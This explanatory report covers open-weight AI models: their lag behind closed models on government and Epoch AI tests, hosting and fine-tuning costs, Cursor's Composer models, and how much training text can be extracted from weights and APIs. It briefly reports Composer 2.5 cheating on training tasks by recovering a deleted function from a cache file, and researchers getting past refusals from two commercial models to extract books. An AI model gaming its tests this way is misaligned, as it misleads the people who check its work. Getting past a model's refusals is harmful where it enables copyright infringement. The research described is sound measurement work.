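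The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the results. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, a small difference given the uncertainty in both scores. If Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag would grow from four months to six.

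### Why government tests find a longer lag

CAISI's method resembles the marking of an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 was well ahead, and would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

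V4 Pro looked much better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, where it was about level with closed models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions. The gap was much larger on those two than on well-known public tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
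| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

One explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this plausible and warns that its own four-month estimate may be too short as a result. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects the same of Kimi K3, but he co-founded Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the comparison. CAISI's private tests are better evidence than his impression, but they do not prove that tuning is the cause, because they may also require skills that open models lack.

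How far a model lags behind closed models can depend on the kind of task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this task, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. GLM-5.2 also lagged further on the network attack (nearly seven months) than on the short problems (four months).

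AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and cannot tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or long-term planning. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October 2026.

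AISI's comparison over time is more favourable to open models. AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

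Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models could follow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, up from 11 for GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code. The leading models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws.

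CAISI was also comparing countries, so its eight-month gap between the best Chinese and American models is weak evidence about open models made in the United States. The best of those, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's ranking, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

All four estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. A closed developer may have had a better model for months before releasing it, so its real lead could be longer than any of these figures.

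### Why so much money buys so few months

The leading companies spend many times more than the developers of open models, but they lead by well under a year on most of these measures. One reason is that training a model to the same level of ability takes less and less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. Moonshot used a seventh of that for Kimi K2 two years later, and a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while the original GPT-4 scored 126.

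Another is that followers can skip experiments whose results they already know. Denain and Wu suggest that followers learn from publications and rumours, from studying the leading models' behaviour, and from training on those models' outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

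Moonshot, another developer of open models, started Kimi K2 from an architecture similar to the one DeepSeek had published for V3. It increased the number of expert blocks from 256 to 384. It also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones, which reduced the computation needed to process long texts. Moonshot then published its own design and the experiments behind these choices.

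## What does it cost to reuse a published model?

Starting from published weights avoids paying for pretraining, but the cost of using them varies widely. A short question to Kimi K3 through a commercial host costs less than a cent. A company can also run the model on hardware it controls, or train an adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts the model to a particular task. At the expensive end, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, says it used about three times as much computation to adapt a Kimi model as it took to train the base model.

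### Renting from a host

Hosts charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Its price page, *MoonshotAI*, listed 19 companies serving Kimi K3 in late November 2026. The most common price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is also what Moonshot charges. Output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50. The cheapest host was the slowest, at 22 tokens a second, but another charged ten cents more and was five times as fast.

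Suppose a company wants 500-token summaries of 10,000 reports, each 5,000 tokens long. At the most common price for Kimi K3, the 50 million input tokens cost $150 and the 5 million output tokens cost $75, a total of $225. The real bill would be higher, because Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers and the reasoning is charged as output. With 1,500 tokens of reasoning per report, the total would double to $450.

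The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), so the same job would cost $150 before any reasoning. Customers who can wait for the results can run it as a batch job at 60% of the standard rate, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, which lowers the cost to $90 plus some fees for temporary storage.

Repeated input is also cheaper, because a host can keep the intermediate results instead of computing them again. Coding agents send much of the same text with every request. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for repeated input to Kimi K3, and says that such input makes up more than 90% of the total in coding work. At 90%, the average input price would be $0.57 per million tokens. OpenRouter's records of what customers paid show averages below a dollar for most listings.

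A company that hosts an open-weight model does not have to earn back the cost of training, and it competes with other companies selling the same model. Even so, open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Solvimon notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list price as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The customer's total cost also depends on how many tokens each model needs for a task.

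Demand for open-weight models has grown quickly. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) reports figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway that gives software developers access to many models. Open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. The share among all businesses is probably lower, because developers who use a gateway can already switch between models easily.

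### Running the model on one's own hardware

The first requirement is memory. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, and every group of 32 shares a scaling factor that adds about a quarter of a bit per parameter. If all the parameters were stored this way, they would take up roughly 1.5 terabytes. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the attention layers and several other parts stay at higher precision, so the actual total is somewhat higher. The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can run to a million tokens.

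The model's page on Dell's Hugging Face portal lists one compatible Dell machine, the XE9780 with Nvidia B300 chips. Such a server normally holds eight B300s with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. Nvidia lists only its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, as supported hardware.

For efficiency, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. Spreading the model's 896 expert blocks over more chips means each chip stores fewer of them and has more room for users' text, so the system can serve many people at once.

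A smaller model needs far less hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft with cloud prices from around the start of 2026, gives a rental price of about $500 a month for an L4 and $74 an hour for a server with eight B200s, the chip just below the B300. A B300 server would probably cost at least that much.

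| | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights at about 4 bits | 16 gigabytes | 1.5 terabytes or more |
| Hardware | One Nvidia L4 | One server with eight Nvidia B300s |
| Cloud rental, running all month | About $500 | $54,000 or more |

At the same hourly rate, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $430,000 a month.

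Whether self-hosting saves money depends mostly on how much the hardware is used. The company with the reports could run its $225 job through a host 240 times for $54,000. Its own server would become cheaper only at about eight such jobs a day, every day, and the company would still have to pay someone to maintain it.

Hosts can keep their chips busy by pooling many customers. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports that each chip processed 3,976 tokens a second while every user received 50 tokens a second, at $0.12 per million tokens. A chip with a tenth of that traffic would cost the same to rent, so each million tokens would cost $1.20. These figures are not comparable to the $15 price for output, because they count input and output together and the test imitated coding agents, which send a lot of repeated input.

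Some companies run a model themselves to keep their data private or to make sure the model stays available, rather than to save money. Moonshot, for example, plans to retire all its Kimi K2 models from its API by the end of December 2026, but this will not affect downloaded copies.

### Training an adapter

A general-purpose model may not know a company's products or write in the format its software expects. Instructions in the prompt can often fix this. When they don't, the usual next step is fine-tuning. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

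LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Much of a model consists of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W. The number r is called the rank, and it is small. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and each entry of BA is one number from B multiplied by one from A.

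Kimi K2 and K3 represent each token internally by 7,168 numbers, so 7,168 × 7,168 is a realistic size for a matrix. It contains about 51 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain

16 × (7,168 + 7,168) = 229,376

or about 0.45% as many. The price of this saving is a restriction on what training can change. It cannot adjust each of the 51 million entries independently, only in combinations that 16 columns and 16 rows can produce.

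Training usually begins with B set to zero, so the adapted model starts identical to the original. Afterwards the user can add BA into W, which leaves the model no slower than before, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Kimi K2 has 61 layers (Digital Applied, 2026), so an adapter for one such matrix in each layer would hold 14 million numbers and take 28 megabytes. A host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer.

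In the original experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by training only 4.7 million. On three tests of language and database queries, the adapted model scored about as well as, or better than, a version with every parameter fine-tuned. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning gave more mixed results. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on mathematics and programming, with up to 20 billion tokens. LoRA at common ranks learned less than full fine-tuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that the two methods performed about equally on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training, and in reinforcement learning. An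 adapter is therefore a reasonable way to teach a model a task or a style of answering, but is less suitable for teaching it a whole field.

The arithmetic is very cheap. Of the usual six FLOP per active parameter per token, two go to working out how each weight should change. LoRA can skip nearly all of that work, because the original weights stay fixed. For an adapter trained on 50 million tokens, Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters give

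4 × 32 billion × 50 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about one part in 465,000 of the model's pretraining. Under the same assumptions that put pretraining at $6.7 million (25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour), the adapter would take a little over seven GPU-hours and cost $14.

### Why nobody gets the adapter for $14

The seven GPU-hours of training can't be done on one chip, because all 1.04 trillion parameters of Kimi K2 have to be in memory, even though LoRA changes none of them. At 16 bits they take up about 2.1 terabytes, so a team using 80-gigabyte chips needs at least 26, and in practice four servers with eight chips each. Those 32 chips could finish the arithmetic in about a quarter of an hour, but the team also pays for them while it loads the weights, fixes mistakes in its setup, tries several learning rates and tests the results. Using all 32 chips for a day costs $1,536.

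Storing the frozen weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte chip by storing its weights at 4 bits each and training an adapter on top at higher precision. At 4 bits, Kimi K2's parameters would take up about 520 gigabytes and fit on one server. Training every parameter takes more memory, and Moonshot's own setup for this needed at least 256 chips.

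Data can cost much more than the chips. If each training example is 1,000 tokens, 50 million tokens is 50,000 examples. Paying people $40 an hour to write them, at five minutes each, would cost about $167,000. Another model can write them for far less, if its developer's terms allow it and someone checks that the examples are good enough.

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7.2 GPU-hours at $2 | $14 |
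| Computers | 32 GPUs for a day | $1,536 |
| Examples from Kimi K3 | 50 million output tokens at $15 per million | $750 |
| Examples from people | 50,000 at five minutes each | $167,000 |

The adapter costs about $2,300 when trained on examples from Kimi K3, or about 1/2,900 of the $6.7 million price of Kimi K2's pretraining computation. With examples from people, the fraction rises to about 1/40. The pretraining figure excludes data and staff, so both fractions slightly overstate the adapter's relative cost. The draft on open technology gives typical computing costs of about $10,000 for fine-tuning and $10 million for training from scratch, a ratio of 1 to 1,000.

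The team also has to test whether the adapter works. Public benchmarks may have little to do with the task, so the team must collect realistic test cases, decide what counts as a good answer, and check that the model has not become worse at something else. They have to repeat this work whenever the company changes models.

In a 2026 investigation, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined three American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that the models' attractions were low prices, the freedom to customise and competitive performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's servers. One of them, a fine-tuned model, summarises about 250,000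 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That low threshold suggests a company can put an open model to work without spending much. DoorDash could replace most of these models almost immediately, but replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

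### What Alpaca did for $600

The best-known early example of cheap reuse is Alpaca, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released in March 2023. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, a base model. They spent less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions with answers, using 175 tasks written by people as a starting point. Training all of LLaMA's weights on these examples took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100. Within days, a hobby project called Alpaca-LoRA got similar results with an adapter on a single gaming card.

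Five of the Stanford researchers compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Many people took this to mean that $600 could buy a model as good as OpenAI's.

The $600 paid for changing the model's behaviour. Meta had used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model, while fine-tuning it into Alpaca took 24, so nearly all of Alpaca's knowledge came from Meta's training. The researchers reported that Alpaca often stated falsehoods fluently, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma.

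Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of training more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other abilities the examples did not specifically cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which made their weaknesses hard for raters to notice. Starting from a larger base model helped a good deal, whereas adding more examples helped little.

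Those experiments used small models and plain imitation, so they don't establish a limit on what post-training can add, but they explain why the choice of base model matters so much. By 2026, a company could start with a published model that was already close to the best closed ones and spend its money improving it at one kind of work.

### Cursor's Composer models

Anysphere did this on a much larger scale. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for programming inside Cursor. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere compared several base models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming, and whether they could keep track of a program's state. It chose Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 with the same 1.04 trillion parameters.

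The team first continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. It used passages of about 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could work with large collections of files. It then briefly trained the model on specific coding tasks.

To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team repeated it on a much smaller Qwen model with three amounts of computation, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards.

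Reinforcement learning came next and updated every parameter. Composer 2 attempted programming tasks in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. The training program rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised the model for taking too long over easy requests.

Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, the average success rate should rise while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds stays flat. Both rose in Cursor's tests. This suggests that the extra training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, although the tests covered only programming and the company ran them itself.

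Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 47.9 for its predecessor, Composer 1.5. On a multilingual software-repair test it scored 73.7, up from 65.9. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports these scores and notes that Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi. An outside developer recognised Kimi as the base model within a day, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), which said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

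Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, Dataconomy reports, leaving three quarters for Cursor's own training. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was about 85%, according to a launch graphic cited in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. Both versions start from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, so if Cursor counted the same way each time, its own computation grew from three times the base model's to nearly six times.

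Anysphere has not published the underlying FLOP counts. If the base had taken only as much computation as Kimi K2's pretraining, three times that would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $20 million at the prices used above. The true cost was probably higher, because Moonshot had trained K2.5 well beyond K2 and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

| Way of reusing a Kimi model | Added computation, relative to the base |
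|---|---|
| Adapter on 50 million tokens | 1/465,000 of pretraining |
| Composer 2 | About 3 times |
| Composer 2.5 | Nearly 6 times |

Some of the growth went to harder exercises. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the newer model trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes its original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and Cursor had to build monitoring tools to catch this.

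If the self-reported shares are right, Anysphere avoided a quarter of Composer 2's total computation and about 15% of Composer 2.5's by starting from Kimi K2.5, which is less than the phrase "built on an open model" might suggest. It also avoided the experiments and failed runs behind the base model, which are not included in those percentages, and could start immediately on the part of the work it knew best.

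### What the weights do not supply

Cursor's team could measure Kimi K2.5's programming ability but could not look up which code Moonshot had used to train it. Anyone who continues training a model without its original dataset has this problem. They may pay to train it on material that was already in the dataset, or miss a gap they would have noticed there.

The weights also do not include the training recipe, meaning the order and proportions of the data, the settings of the training program and the experiments that led to them. Moonshot publishes technical reports that explain part of the recipe. It attributes a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 partly to a new architecture and partly to better training methods and data. Outsiders can read the architecture from the published files, but they would have to work out much of the rest themselves.

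For the same reason, having one generation of a model is not enough to make the next. Kimi K3 has 896 expert blocks, compared with 384 in Kimi K2, and new kinds of layers that relate tokens to one another, so a developer could not turn K2 into K3 just by training it for longer. Users of open weights can improve the model they have, but for a better starting point they must wait for another release or pay for pretraining.

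When Anysphere introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computation. Anysphere may also have political reasons to stop relying on Moonshot. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere could still use its coding tasks, tests and training software for a model of its own, but it would also need a pretraining dataset and a training recipe.

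## How much training text can be recovered word for word from the weights?

A developer trying to extract a pretraining dataset from someone else's published model would recover very little of it word for word. Researchers have recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but that model has memorized only about 0.6% of passages picked at random from a large collection of books.

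### How much a model can store

A model's size limits how much text it can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training models on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information each dataset contained. As they increased the size of the datasets, the amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models built like GPT. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

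At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store

8 billion × 3.6 / 8 = 3.6 billion bytes

or 3.6 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, since no model in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. Morris and colleagues put the same text at about 7 terabytes, but even that is nearly 2,000 times what the model could hold.

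The comparison is a little unfair, because a model does not have to store the parts of a text that it could predict anyway. In information theory, a token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. If a model that has not memorized a 50-token passage gives each token a probability of one in eight, the passage takes 150 bits. A model that has memorized it and gives each token a probability of 90% needs only about 8 bits, so its weights store the other 142 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 40 parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that used all its capacity this way could hold about 200 million such passages, or 10 billion tokens, which is still only about 0.07% of its training text.

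A useful model holds less than this because it needs capacity for other things. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorized less and relied more on general patterns.

Other experiments give different limits on how much a model can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes two leading estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. The figure depends on the kind of data and how long the model trains on it, but by any of these estimates, a model could hold at most a tiny share of its training text.

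### Why some passages stay in the weights

Training adjusts the parameters slightly each time a passage appears. The effect of a single appearance can easily disappear among trillions of other tokens, but adjustments towards the same words add up if the passage appears thousands of times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

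A model can memorize parts of a book without training on the book itself, because famous texts appear on the web many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft had not trained Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the model could continue the text in only four small areas. These contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

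Larger models also memorize more. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorized most of Coates's book, the 8-billion-parameter version much less. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate passages from the training data, though a famous quotation may remain in thousands of otherwise different pages.

### The probability of getting a passage out

To test whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers usually split it in two. They give the model the first part, the prefix, and look at how likely it is to continue with the true second part, the suffix. The probability q of the exact suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

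q = Π p(xₜ | prefix, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Even a model that gives each correct token a high probability rarely generates a long suffix exactly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the probability q of generating all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens, q is about 0.003%.

Each attempt misses the suffix with probability 1 − q. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is therefore

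1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 90% chance of success, the number of attempts n must be at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q), where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With q = 0.01, this is 229.1, so it takes 230 attempts.

| Probability of the suffix (q) | Attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

The person making the attempts also has to recognise the right answer. Someone who does not already have the passage may get 230 plausible continuations and have no way to tell which one is in the training text.

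A researcher with the weights can calculate q by running the model once on the whole passage, even when q is too small for anyone ever to see the suffix in a sample.

API users generally have to generate continuations and count matches with the training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an output whose probability is 1%. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 attempts.

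That work also shows that counting only exact matches misses a lot of recoverable text. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model gave the exact suffix a probability of 14%, but the exact suffix and two near-identical versions had a combined probability of 36%. On Wikipedia text, the share of passages that researchers could extract from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when they allowed small differences. Computing the exact total probability of all near matches would be impractical, because there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. The researchers instead used the weights to search for the likeliest continuations, which gives a lower bound on that total and takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

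### Books in open-weight models

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers, including Meta, had used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 books at random. The other half included works by authors who were suing Meta, some very popular titles and some obscure ones.

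For each test, they took 100 tokens from the book and used the first 50 as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. They computed q, then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the test. *The Great Gatsby* alone required about 27,000 of these overlapping tests. They counted a suffix as extracted if q was at least 0.1%.

The study's more than 3,000 experiments took 394 GPU-days in total, which would cost about $19,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, or roughly $6 per experiment. Sampling would have cost far more. At Kimi K3's usual API prices, 100,000 attempts at one 50-token suffix would cost $90, even without any reasoning. Doing this for every test of *The Great Gatsby* would cost about $2.4 million. An API user who only wanted to find the most strongly memorized passages could spend much less.

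Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows the share of each book that fell within at least one suffix whose probability reached the stated level.

| Model | Book | q of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
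| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book it trains on. Models of similar size also differed a lot. Cooper and colleagues could extract 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B in 50-token pieces, but only about 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

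The result also depends on how much of the book the researcher supplies as a prefix. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could be recovered from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The share hardly changed for other books, and many passages could not be recovered however long the prefix was.

To check that the method was not counting lucky guesses, the researchers also ran it on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix came close to the 0.1% threshold. The most likely suffix in Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

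Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires a copy of the book to supply the prefixes. The researchers therefore tried to extract all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, and gave the model its own earlier output as context for each new stretch. When the output would have stopped at the end of a chapter, their program added the next chapter heading.

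The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and italics. Beam search makes no random choices, so anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the experiment. Few of the other books could be reproduced this way, because the method needs a model that has memorized almost every page.

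### Books from commercial APIs

Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent extraction. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. Two of the 13 were out of copyright. The researchers gave each model a short passage from a book's opening and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but the researchers had to get past refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

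They counted only blocks of nearly exact text, each with at least 100 matching words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
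| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the models got past the first stage with a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended.

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but the rest of the book may still be in its weights. Someone with the weights could find out by computing q for the later chapters, but Ahmed and colleagues had only the text that the APIs returned.

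A provider can still respond to a finding like this. The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app, though the researchers do not say their work was the reason. Their method still worked on some systems in December. Meta cannot withdraw copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded.

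### What counts as evidence of memorization

Morris and colleagues conclude that producing a text does not, on its own, prove that a model has memorized it. They give the example of a sum, which a model that can add may answer correctly without having seen it in training. A model can also copy text from its prompt or guess a common phrase.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues accept that point but argue that researchers can solve the problem by running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. The model cannot have memorized that text, so the results show how often ordinary prediction produces a match.

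A test on Olmo 2, whose training data is public, compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated before the model's training data ended with 5,000 from articles dated afterwards. With a 10-token suffix, the model's most likely continuation matched 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The one newer passage behind the 0.04% contained text from before the cutoff, so the true false-alarm rate was probably lower still.

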